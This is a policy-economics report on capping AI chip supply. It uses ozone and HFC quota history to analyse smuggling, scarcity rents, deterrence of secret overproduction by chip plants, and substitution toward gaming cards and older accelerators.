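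Governments did not add import and export licensing to the treaty until 1997, after smuggling had become a large business. The black market then moved to developing countries, where limits on CFCs began in 1999. By 2005, illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals still amounted to an estimated 10 to 20 percent of legal trade, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

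The phase-out succeeded anyway. Countries have eliminated 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Antarctic ozone layer should return to its pre-1980 state around 2066, according to a UN speech in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*. Smugglers had relied largely on gas still made legally in other countries, and that supply shrank as the limits reached those countries too.

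### Paying developing countries to comply

Developing countries accepted the limits partly because richer ones agreed to pay for compliance. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, an average of about $425,000 per project. Under the treaty, the Fund pays the agreed "incremental costs" of compliance. For example, if a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on a production line anyway, and one that avoids CFCs costs $2.6 million, the eligible cost is $600,000. An executive committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries approves the spending.

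The American tax raised $1.88 billion in three years, equal to about two fifths of all the grants the Fund has made since the early 1990s. Congress put the money into the general budget instead of reserving it for the Fund, but the comparison suggests that the rents from a cap can be large relative to the cost of helping poorer countries comply.

The Fund depends on contributions that governments renegotiate every three years. Governments provided a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated a need of $1.23 to $1.69 billion for the next three years. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that governments approved $695 million in November. That would be a large cut, but the figure could be a misprint, since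 it has the same digits as the previous $965 million.

### Free HFC quotas in the European Union

The EU began to limit HFCs in 2015, four years before an amendment to the Montreal Protocol required any country to do so. It set the limit in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Companies needed quota to sell HFCs in the EU, and they received it free. New companies could also apply, but they started with small amounts.

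Prices hardly moved for two years because companies had stockpiled gas in 2014. They rose sharply in mid-2017, before the limit fell to 63 percent of its original base in January 2018. In early 2018 common HFCs cost 6 to 13 times their original price, according to the European Commission's *The availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020). Buyers had hoarded again, and companies in Poland had stored four times the country's annual use, according to Polish data. The price therefore rose before the shortage, as in the earlier calculation of an announced chip cap.

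Öko-Recherche, a consultancy that monitors refrigerant prices, found that buyers paid less than €2 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014 and €7 to €23 in early 2018. On a quota of about 101 million tonnes, an increase of €5 to €21 per tonne would be worth €0.5 to €2.1 billion a year. Quota holders, distributors and anyone with old stock shared that gain, which probably stayed at the higher figure for only months.

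The prices also imply very inelastic demand. If buyers in 2018 still wanted the original quantity at the old price, the constant-elasticity formula used earlier for chips gives an elasticity of about 0.2 to 0.3. Hoarding exaggerated the peak, but prices were still 4 to 6 times their 2015 level at the end of 2019, which also implies an elasticity of about 0.3. Demand was probably inelastic partly because gas is a small part of the cost of running a refrigerator or air conditioner. Chips are a much larger part of the cost of an AI service, so this elasticity shouldn't be applied to them.

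Free quota also attracted new companies, and the number of businesses in the bulk HFC market grew from just over 100 to about 2,500, many with only small amounts of quota. The Commission observed that many of them appeared to belong to the same groups and passed quota among themselves. This looks like the splitting of firms predicted in earlier sections for free chip quotas. But some were manufacturers or users that had decided to import for themselves, and the added competition may have helped bring prices down.

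### The dispute over illegal HFCs

The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated in 2019 that companies had exceeded the 2018 quota for putting HFCs on the EU market, 101.2 million tonnes, by 16.3 million tonnes (all these figures are in carbon dioxide equivalent). Companies later reported sales of 100.2 million tonnes for that year, just within the quota. The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade* (2019) attributes the difference partly to the estimate's assumption that EU production was 49.6 million tonnes, when companies reported only 35.3 million. The company reports refute the estimate, but they reveal little about smuggling because smuggled gas doesn't appear in them.

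The refrigerant makers' association then published a higher number. EFCTC's *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (2020) put illegal imports in 2018 at up to 34 million tonnes. EFCTC (2020) reached this total by adding two parts:

- 19 million tonnes is the gap between the HFCs that China recorded as exports to the EU and those the EU recorded as imports from China.
- 15 million tonnes is the part of Chinese exports to neighboring countries that EFCTC thought was probably on its way into the EU, because normal market growth could not explain it.

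The Commission had already found problems with such data. It compared Chinese and European records for three years and found a large gap in 2016, when EU prices had hardly risen, but none in 2017, when they soared. Smuggling should have produced the opposite pattern. Chinese exporters may also not know a shipment's final destination, and the names of the gases are easy to confuse. Even Oxera, the consultancy that assembled the data for EFCTC, said only that illegal trade "could be one of the reasons" for the discrepancies.

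EFCTC later raised its estimate. Climate Control News reports a maximum of 31 million tonnes for 2019 and 73 million for 2018 and 2019 together, which implies 42 million for 2018. The table compares each estimate with the quota and with the supply that the cap removed. The second comparison gives the leakage, which is the supply gained outside the cap as a share of the supply removed by it. If 101.2 million tonnes was 63 percent of the original supply, the cap removed about 59 million.

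| Estimate for 2018 | Illegal supply (million tonnes) | Share of quota | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Investigation Agency | 16.3 | 16% | 27% |
| EFCTC, first estimate | Up to 34 | Up to 34% | Up to 57% |
| EFCTC, later estimate | Up to 42 | Up to 42% | Up to 71% |

The Commission accepts that smuggling occurs but says its scale cannot be reliably estimated from the data. Both sides have an interest in the estimate, since EFCTC's members lose sales to smugglers and the Commission is responsible for the quota system.

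A fall in seizures doesn't prove that smuggling has fallen. The Commission took a sharp fall in Polish seizures between 2018 and 2019 as a sign that enforcement was working, because border guards had kept up the same effort. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024) notes a later decline across Europe and suggests that officials may be looking less or that smugglers have adapted. The agency's undercover investigators found traders in Spain, Bulgaria and Türkiye who offered gas from outside the quota system, which is good evidence that the illegal trade continues but doesn't show how large it is.

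Reports of illegal HFCs began in 2016, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Doors Wide Open*. Smuggling therefore seems to have started before the large price rise, perhaps because smugglers expected it.

The legal supply of HFCs fell 37 percent by weight and 47 percent by warming effect between 2015 and 2019, according to the preamble to the EU's new regulation (European Union, 2024). These figures leave out smuggled gas, so total supply fell by less. But EFCTC's highest estimate of smuggling in 2019, 31 million tonnes, is about a fifth of the original supply, so even at that level total supply would have fallen by more than a quarter by warming effect.

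### The quota charge

Under the 2024 regulation, companies must pay €3 for each tonne of quota, according to EFCTC's *F-Gas Regulation*. Importers of air conditioners and other equipment already filled with HFCs can buy authorizations from quota holders, and the price of these authorizations roughly indicates what quota is worth. They cost €14 to €20 per tonne in the third quarter of 2023 and averaged €16.60, according to Öko-Recherche's *Monitoring of refrigerant prices against the background of Regulation (EU) No 517/2014* (2023). At the average price, the €3 charge recovers about 18 percent of the quota's value and leaves companies with €13.60 per tonne.

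The authorization price is an imperfect guide because it can swing widely. Some companies reported paying more than €40 in 2018, but the price had fallen to between €1 and €4 by the end of 2019, after importers had saved up about two and a half years' worth of authorizations. A €3 charge would have taken most of the quota's value at that time. The new regulation cuts supply faster, by 94.8 percent from the 2015 base by 2030, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *A Concise Guide to the EU F-Gas Regulation* (2026). If quota becomes more valuable as a result, a fixed charge will capture a smaller share of the rent.

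### How AI chips differ from refrigerants

Users of refrigerants could switch to substitutes. By 1989 a gas with only 5 percent of CFC-12's power to destroy ozone was on sale, and American makers of disposable food packaging had switched to it. Du Pont spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 alone, despite EPA's worry that windfall profits would delay their development. In the EU, carbon dioxide, ammonia and propane were available at about the price of HFCs before the cap, although they often required new equipment. These substitutes do the same job with less damage to the ozone layer or the climate, whereas a substitute for an AI chip would supply the computing power that a cap is meant to limit.

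Demand for refrigerants also grew slowly compared with the production of AI computing power. US production of the two main CFCs rose 11 and 14 percent between 1986 and 1987, so a freeze at the 1986 level would have left supply 10 to 13 percent below demand after a year of such growth. CNAS estimated that production of AI computing power was growing more than threefold a year. If demand grew as fast, a freeze would leave supply about two thirds below demand after one year.

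Gas is harder to trace than chips, because a chip's maker can number each one. A trader in Türkiye told undercover investigators that his company relabeled HFCs as a refrigerant that needs no quota, and others moved gas from illegal disposable cylinders into refillable ones. However, chips are much easier to carry. The 20 million pounds of CFCs that entered the United States in one year were worth $260 to $400 million on the black market, about as much as 90 to 130 B300 servers at the prices quoted in Shenzhen in December 2026.

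Escaped gases can also be measured in the air, and these measurements have shown that emissions of one HFC, HFC-23, don't match what countries report. Inspectors have no similar independent way to check the world's total stock of AI chips, though satellites can find large data centers.

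## Deterring secret overproduction by chip plants

A plant that secretly exceeded its quota would add to the world's computing power, unlike a smuggler who diverts chips after sale. Plants would be easier to inspect than chips scattered across many countries, because only a few plants can make the processors for leading AI chips. But a plant can earn so much from each hidden chip that inspections may not stop it unless the penalty for cheating is also large enough.

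### The gain and the penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about its average profit, cheating doesn't pay if:

p × F > G

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. The penalty therefore has to exceed *G*/*p*.

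Suppose a silicon wafer has room for about 60 large dies, the individual processors that a plant cuts from it. Some leading AI chips combine two such dies, so one wafer is enough for about 30 chips if none of the dies is defective. A plant that hides 100 wafers then has 3,000 unreported chips. If each one brings $200,000 of extra profit, the gain is $600 million, and with a 10 percent chance of detection the penalty must exceed $6 billion. (If the authorities also confiscate the gain, a further penalty of $5.4 billion is enough.)

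An extra profit of $200,000 per chip is high, though the prices quoted for banned B300s in Shenzhen exceed American prices by even more. In the earlier example, where a cap raises the legal price to $50,000, a plant gains $35,000 on each chip it sells to a forbidden buyer. It would gain $105 million from 100 hidden wafers, so a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough to deter it.

The plant would also have fewer chips to sell than you would estimate from the wafer count, and it would keep less of the money from selling them. The corrections in this table use invented numbers.

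| Correction | Chips | Profit per chip | Total gain | Penalty needed at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | $200,000 | $600 million | $6.0 billion |
| 30% of dies are defective | 2,100 | $200,000 | $420 million | $4.2 billion |
| 5% of chips fail in packaging | 2,000 | $200,000 | $400 million | $4.0 billion |
| Memory makers, packagers and middlemen take $80,000 per chip | 2,000 | $120,000 | $240 million | $2.4 billion |
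| Extra supply lowers the price by $20,000 | 2,000 | $100,000 | $200 million | $2.0 billion |

The payment to suppliers is large because they would also be breaking the law and would want a share of the profit. The last correction assumes that forbidden buyers already get 20,000 chips a year at $230,000 each. With a price elasticity of 1, another 2,000 chips would lower that price by about 9 percent. Together the corrections remove two thirds of the gain, but $200 million is still a lot of money for 100 wafers, which fit into four standard carriers.

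If the hidden chips compete with legal ones, a large producer also lowers the price of its own legal output. In the straight-line example at the start of this report, each additional chip lowers the market price by half a cent. For every hidden chip, a company with a quota of 3 million chips loses $15,000 on its legal sales and keeps only $5,000 of the $20,000 rent, while a company with a quota of 600,000 loses $3,000 and keeps $17,000. With a quota of 4 million or more, overproduction isn't profitable even without inspectors. Small producers are therefore more likely to cheat than a dominant one, unless the dominant one can sell to forbidden buyers without affecting the legal price.

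### Known plants and hidden plants

A company could overproduce at a plant known to inspectors or build a secret one. A known plant already has the machines, the staff and a legitimate reason to buy materials, so the company would only have to misreport its output, for example by recording good wafers as scrap or as phone chips.

Inspectors could look for secret overproduction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider inspections of chip plants highly feasible and think they would take less than a year to develop. These inspections would include human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists inspections to confirm that a plant makes no more than a permitted number of chips.

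Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the site and x-ray some of them. These checks worked for missiles, which need a large truck, but four wafer carriers would fit in a car, so inspectors at a chip plant would have to watch the production line as well as the gate. They would also have to decide where the plant ends. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an overhead track can move wafers between two plants of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so a count at only one of them could miss part of the output.

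Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a leading-edge chip plant is too large and complex to build covertly, and expect this to remain true for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart say a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build and that whistleblower programs and international rules might together be enough to expose one. A hidden plant would need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and a secret source of HBM.

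A hidden plant would also cost much more than misreporting 100 wafers at an existing plant, which requires almost no investment. If the hidden plant cost $20 billion and earned $100,000 on each chip, it would have to sell 200,000 chips to recover the investment, and inspectors would have years to find it.

These judgments are plausible, but they come from researchers who have proposed international limits on AI, and nobody has tested the judgments by trying to find a hidden plant. They could also become outdated. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that former ASML engineers finished building a prototype lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, and a working prototype is still far from a plant that makes chips in quantity. But the project shows that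 a state can keep a large effort secret for some time, and China might eventually be able to equip a plant without ASML.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden plants to become feasible if governments have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, because a violator could then manage with a simpler plant. But they think inspectors would lose the ability to find small data centers before that happened. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and MIRI's draft would do this. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's consensus, because a country could use the equipment for many years after leaving the agreement.

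### Checking wafers, memory and packaging against each other

An AI chip needs fixed amounts of several components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that TSMC's advanced packaging process connects the processor dies and memory stacks through a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't make the connections dense enough. If each chip has two dies and eight memory stacks, a company that reports making a million chips should have used about 2 million good dies and 8 million stacks. If the memory makers delivered 9 million stacks, inspectors would ask the company to account for the extra million.

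Epoch AI already makes a rough version of this calculation from public information. It converts estimated chip sales into wafers, packaging capacity and memory, and compares the results with other estimates. The main uncertainties are chip sales, the share of dies that work, the number of chips per wafer, and inventories that companies report in dollars instead of units. Inspectors with access to company records could reduce all these uncertainties, but some losses would remain hard to verify.

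Suppose a plant processes 100,000 wafers a year and inspectors know the share of working dies only to within one percentage point. Up to 60,000 dies, enough for 30,000 chips, could then go unaccounted for. The plant could hide 2,000 chips a year within that margin, but not 200,000. Cross-checks are therefore much better at limiting the scale of cheating than at preventing it. The margin matters less if inspectors count the dies that pass testing instead of estimating them from wafers.

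Cross-checks also force a cheater to involve other companies. If the processor plant, the memory maker and the packager each have an independent 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is caught is 27 percent. The penalty then needs to be only 3.7 times the gain instead of ten. This advantage shrinks if one company does all three jobs. Samsung, for example, makes processors and HBM and packages chips.

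Plants treat their defect rates as trade secrets, so they would resist giving them to inspectors from a rival country. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during production, recommends neutral verifiers and privacy-protecting ways to share data. It also finds that no single technique gives enough protection. The survey covers tampering rather than overproduction, but both problems call for several independent checks.

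### The limits of fines

In Becker's model, a government can save money on inspections by inspecting rarely and punishing harshly. A 1 percent chance of a $20 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 10 percent chance of a $2 billion fine. Fines also cost society little because they transfer money from one party to another, whereas prisons cost money to run.

A company can't pay more than it owns, which limits how much a fine can deter it. TSMC could pay a $2 billion fine, but a small packaging company with $500 million in assets could not. If the small company stood to gain $200 million from secret overproduction, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40 percent to deter it, however large the official fine. Its owners could lower the effective penalty further by paying themselves the profits before inspectors arrived.

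Harsh penalties can also make punishment less likely because, as Becker notes, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Suppose a violation has a 12 percent chance of leading to a $2 billion fine, for an expected cost of $240 million. If doubling the fine to $4 billion makes courts so cautious that the chance drops to 5 percent, the expected cost falls to $200 million. A court might be especially hesitant if the fine could close a plant that also makes chips for cars and hospitals.

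Becker also cites two studies of serious crimes in the United States, such as robbery and car theft, which found that the chance of punishment usually had more effect than its severity. Those crimes are a weak guide to how chip companies decide. But a plant manager who expects a bonus now and a job elsewhere in three years may well care little about a remote chance of a huge corporate fine.

The most serious problem arises when the government that is supposed to punish the plant benefits from the cheating. It might tax the profits, own part of the company, or want the chips for its own AI program. Such a government could ignore violations, or announce a large fine and return the money as a subsidy. If the state owned the company, the fine would only move public money from one account to another. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic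 enforcement and what response would deter violations.

In that case the penalty has to fall on the country. The United States put this kind of pressure on Japan with tariffs in 1987. The tariffs covered only a few products, such as color televisions and power tools, but MITI's guidelines on memory chip output had more effect afterward. But that dispute was between allies and involved $300 million of trade. China or the United States would have much more to gain from secret AI chips, and more ability to retaliate.

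### Quotas, equipment and bonds

Regulators could take away a cheater's quota instead of fining it. A company with a quota of 100,000 chips a year and a rent of $20,000 on each would lose $2 billion for every year of suspension, even if it didn't have the cash to pay a fine that large. But a suspension would also hurt customers. If TSMC lost its quota, nobody could replace most of its output, so the company might doubt that governments would carry out the threat. A smaller penalty, such as losing ten chips of future quota for every hidden chip, would be more believable.

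Equipment makers could also stop servicing the plant. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software, so the plant would gradually produce less without them. The Netherlands could impose this penalty on ASML's customers even if the plant's own government objected. Like a suspension, the penalty would also reduce the plant's output of ordinary chips, and a country that expected it would have another reason to develop its own machines.

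A bond solves the bankruptcy problem. The company deposits money before it receives its quota and forfeits the deposit if inspectors prove a violation. In the corrected example, a $2 billion bond would be enough if the chance of detection were 10 percent. If the company borrowed the money at 8 percent and the deposit earned 4 percent, the bond would cost it $80 million a year. A leading chipmaker could easily pay that, but the expense could keep a small one out of the market.

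An international body could hold the bond outside the plant's home country, so that a friendly government could not return it. An independent tribunal would have to decide whether the plant forfeits the bond, because a regulator that kept the money would profit from finding violations.

### Informants and confessions

Many people would know about a hidden production run. Suppose 50 people do, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39 percent, in the first year and 78 percent over three years. Such reports would raise the chance of detection far above the 10 percent assumed so far.

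Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs to be effective for many kinds of agreement, and MIRI's draft includes protections and incentives for people who report hidden chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. If an informant received 10 percent of a $2 billion penalty, the reward would be $200 million, as much as the company gained from the 100 wafers, so outbidding it for even one employee would wipe out that gain.

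The assumption of independence is optimistic, since employees who fear the same employer may all stay silent. A company can also divide the work so that few people understand the whole scheme. In a state-run program, an informant might face prison and have no safe way to collect the money. Rewards would therefore work best in countries with independent courts, where the other penalties also work best. Large rewards attract false accusations, so regulators should pay only after an inspection confirms the report.

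Companies can inform on each other too. Competition authorities often offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. Suppose a processor plant, a memory maker and a packager split the $200 million gain equally, and each faces a $2 billion fine. A company that confesses first gives up its $67 million but pays no fine. Staying silent is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of exposure, including through a partner's confession, is below about 3.3 percent. Each company therefore has a reason to confess as soon as it begins to distrust its partners. Immunity doesn't help against a company that does everything itself, and it would encourage cheating if companies could confess and keep the profits.

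### Why prices don't reveal cheating

Members of a private cartel also have to detect cheating, but they have no inspectors. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler argued that they have to infer secret price cuts from changes in who buys from whom. A company that loses more customers than chance would explain may suspect a rival of cheating. This is harder to infer when there are more sellers and when customers switch suppliers more often for ordinary reasons. Stigler also observed that cheating is easy to see when a government opens bids in public. A public register of chip sales would help regulators in a similar way.

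In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled companies that each know their own output and the market price but can't see their rivals' output. Demand varies at random, so a low price could be due to cheating or weak demand. The companies restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, and then all of them produce more for a set period before they return to the restriction. Each one complies because overproducing makes that costly period more likely. Weak demand sometimes triggers these periods even if nobody ever cheats, but if the companies ignored low prices, any of them could cheat safely.

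Hidden production would be hard to infer from the price of AI chips. In the straight-line example, 2,000 hidden chips would lower the legal price of $50,000 by only $10. Even 600,000 hidden chips, a tenth of the cap, would lower it by only 6 percent. By one measure, H100 rents moved 22 percent in about five weeks in August and September 2026. A regulator who cut quotas whenever the price fell would often punish companies that had done nothing wrong. The cartel's remedy would be worse, because it would let every plant make more chips whenever cheating was suspected. Regulators would have to rely on inspections and use prices only to decide where to look.

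The Green and Porter model does apply to a quota holder's motives. The prospect of losing large future rents can deter a company from cheating, even without a fine. Suppose again that its quota earns $2 billion a year and that it would lose the quota permanently if caught. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the future rents are worth $20 billion if the cap lasts indefinitely. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $2 billion, which exceeds even the uncorrected gain of $600 million. But if the company expects the cap to end after one more year, the quota is worth only $1.8 billion. The expected loss is then about $180 million, which is less than the corrected gain of $200 million, so cheating is profitable.

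The threat of losing future rents deters secret overproduction only if the company keeps those rents. A company that buys its quota at full price in a yearly auction has no future rents to lose, so a government that auctions quotas or taxes away the rent would need other penalties, such as forfeited bonds.

### Whether high rents help or hurt compliance

High rents make a hidden chip more profitable, but they also make a quota more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on why the rents are high. In the table, a company holds a tenth of the total quota and considers making 100,000 hidden chips for forbidden buyers, who pay $15,000 above the legal price. It would lose its quota permanently if caught, the cap lasts indefinitely, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The calculation ignores the hidden chips' effect on prices.

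| Situation | Rent per chip | Company's yearly rent | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6 million chips | $20,000 | $12 billion | $3.5 billion | 2.9% |
| Same cap, higher demand | $40,000 | $24 billion | $5.5 billion | 2.3% |
| Cap tightened to 2 million | $40,000 | $8 billion | $5.5 billion | 6.9% |

If demand grows while the cap stays the same, the quota gains value faster than the hidden chips do, so the company has slightly more reason to comply. If governments tighten the cap, it becomes harder to enforce. Each hidden chip earns more and the company has a smaller quota to lose, so the chance of detection has to more than double to deter overproduction.

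High rents make cheating more tempting for everyone who has no quota to lose. That group includes packagers, smugglers, employees who could steal chips, companies that might build a hidden plant, countries outside the agreement, and governments that value secret chips more than their companies' rents. A fixed fine deters them less as rents rise, so regulators would have to raise penalties and rewards along with the price of chips. In theory, high rents can still help keep a few established producers honest, if they keep part of the rent and expect the cap to last.

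## Substitution toward hardware outside the cap

A cap on AI chips applies only to products that meet its legal definition. When those products become scarce, buyers turn to other hardware that can do some of the same work. Leakage, calculated earlier for refrigerants, is the share of the lost computing power that buyers recover this way. If a cap removes 100 units of computing power and buyers recover 15 from uncapped hardware, leakage is 15 percent.

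Substitutes also put an upper limit on the price of capped chips. In the straight-line example, a cap of 6 million chips removes 4 million and raises the price from $30,000 to $50,000. Suppose a gaming card does a fifth of a chip's work and costs $8,000, including the extra electricity and space it needs. Five cards then replace one chip for $40,000, and nobody will pay more than that for a chip while cards are plentiful:

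highest price of a capped chip = full cost of one substitute / share of the chip's work it does

At $40,000 per chip, buyers want the equivalent of 8 million chips, so they buy 10 million cards to make up for the missing 2 million chips. Leakage is 50 percent, and the scarcity rent falls from $120 billion to $60 billion. If card makers could supply only 2 million cards, leakage would be 10 percent and a chip would still cost $48,000. Buyers would pay up to $9,600 for a card, including its extra running costs, so card sellers would collect a scarcity rent too.

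### Substitutes compared with a leading chip

A model produces its answer one token at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters for each token. As AI Central's *Cerebras* explains, memory speed therefore limits this work more than calculating power. The table compares hardware by memory speed, using Nvidia's specifications and US prices from the second half of 2026 except where noted. The B300's price is an eighth of the price of a $600,000 server, while the card prices leave out the server, which makes the cards look cheaper by comparison.

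| Hardware | Price | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Memory speed per dollar (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $75,000 | 8 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card, original list price | $1,999 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| RTX 5090, October | $7,199 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| RTX Pro 6000 workstation card | $16,000 | 1.8 | about 1 |
| Large server processor | over $10,000 without memory | 0.6 | under 0.6 |

**Gaming and workstation cards.** At its original price, the RTX 5090 was a bargain for running models, but most of that advantage was gone by October, when Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* found it at only three resellers. It also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the B300's 288. The RTX Pro 6000 has 96 gigabytes, which is a large part of its appeal to AI developers, according to Engadget's *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold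 to consumers*. Nvidia controls the supply of both cards and has reportedly stopped making the 5090 so that it can use the card's silicon in professional cards.

**Older accelerators.** SMM reports a quote of 34,000 yuan a month for a server of A100s in China. If the server holds the usual eight chips, it offers about 40 percent more memory bandwidth per yuan than a B300 server at April's rent of 190,000 yuan. The A100 compares badly for training, since even the H100 is up to six times as fast. Nobody makes A100s any more, so buyers can only keep existing ones running longer. If a cap led owners to keep running 2 million old chips they would otherwise have scrapped, and each did a tenth of a new chip's work, leakage in the example would be 5 percent.

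**Chips designed just under a legal threshold** can come very close to a leading chip in performance per dollar, because the designer gives up performance only on the specifications the law limits. A maker can also produce them in volume on its existing production lines. Stopping them requires changing the law.

Every data center already has **general processors**, but they are slow at the calculations AI needs. Chipmakers mostly use them for other work. Intel's 2026 demonstration rack used Intel processors for scheduling and other companies' accelerators for the AI work, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*.

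**Training spread over many sites** replaces a large data center rather than a chip, so it adds computing power only if the scattered machines are outside the cap. Communication between the sites slows training. Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, which take up a terabyte, and the sites have to exchange updates of that size over links that carry 12.5 gigabytes a second. Each exchange takes 80 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, they run at a fifth of full speed. Exchanging updates only every hundred steps raises this to 96 percent, but each step then usually improves the model less. Better methods could make distributed training a much stronger substitute. The plan for restraining AI in *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore restrict research on it.

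### China under export controls

The US rule of October 2022 covered chips that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips, 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection from 600 to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with its connection slowed the same way. Both chips performed almost as well as the originals on work done by a single chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

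The United States banned both chips in October 2023 and switched to limits based mainly on processing power, including processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It has between a third and a seventh of the H100's AI performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. To match the calculations per dollar of a $31,000 H100, an H20 would have to cost between about $4,400 and $10,300. But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which is why Phenomenal World (2025) calls the H20 extremely valuable for running models. Washington blocked the H20 in 2025 and then allowed it again, and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

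Chips that complied with the 2022 threshold were still useful for both training and running models, while chips that complied with the 2023 threshold were useful mainly for running them. A chip cap whose threshold left out either memory speed or processing power would likewise encourage designers to stay under the threshold while keeping performance high on the omitted measure.

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies had bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in a year, mostly 5090s and two workstation models. Chinese factories expected to make 3.5 million AI chips, while demand was well over 5 million. Assuming each card did a fifth of the work of a domestic AI chip, a million cards would fill about 13 percent of a gap of 1.5 million chips.

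Some of these cards need rebuilding to fit in server racks. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes workshops that remove the processor and memory from new 5090s and mount them on slimmer boards. The article's guess is that they convert thousands a day, which would come to at least several hundred thousand a year, roughly in line with the Financial Times' total. Nvidia doesn't officially sell the 5090 in China, so middlemen buy up cards elsewhere, and gamers in the United States now face some of the scarcity that export controls were meant to create in China.

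The RTX Pro 6000's price in China rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 in June, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Export controls explain only part of this increase, because the US list price also rose, from $8,565 at launch to $13,250 that June (Nasir, 2026, *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*). If the Chinese price had risen only as fast, the card would have cost about 77,000 yuan. The other 53,000 yuan reflects conditions in China, including the crackdown on smuggling and strong demand for computing.

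Demand for A100s revived for similar reasons. In 2025, before the price of A100 servers tripled, dealers had already begun to rebuild used A100s into systems for running models. Telepolis.pl's *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt* points to limited production of Huawei's newest chip and Huawei software that still lags behind Nvidia's. Even the V100, a design nearly ten years old, has found buyers who use it for medium-sized models, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

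A global cap could leak much more than this. In 2026 gaming cards were scarce partly because Nvidia had moved production to AI chips, which were more profitable. A binding cap would leave plants with spare capacity that could make uncapped cards, which need neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that leading AI chips require. The Chinese evidence also comes from buyers who could smuggle better chips or rent them abroad. Without those options they would presumably have bought more cards.

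### Running models and training them

Substitutes are much better suited to running a finished model than to training a leading one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on sixteen 5090s or two B300s. Training it by common methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes, which would require 500 of the 5090s or 56 B300s just to hold. The chips must also exchange data constantly during training, and a B300's dedicated links to other B300s are about 14 times as fast as the standard connection a 5090 uses. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc tìm cách qua mặt Mỹ để sở hữu chip* gives the same reasons why a rack of converted cards isn't equivalent to a professional AI cluster.

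Buyers in China seem to use the cards accordingly, for what the Financial Times calls simpler workloads, such as processing a user's prompt before the model starts its answer. SMM says demand for the A100 is steady for running models and for small and medium-sized training. Of the substitutes China has tried, only chips designed to stay under a threshold have clearly been used to train a leading model.

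Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed about six to seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Substitute hardware may have helped, but so did smuggled chips and overseas data centers, and we can't work out how much each contributed from the size of the gap.

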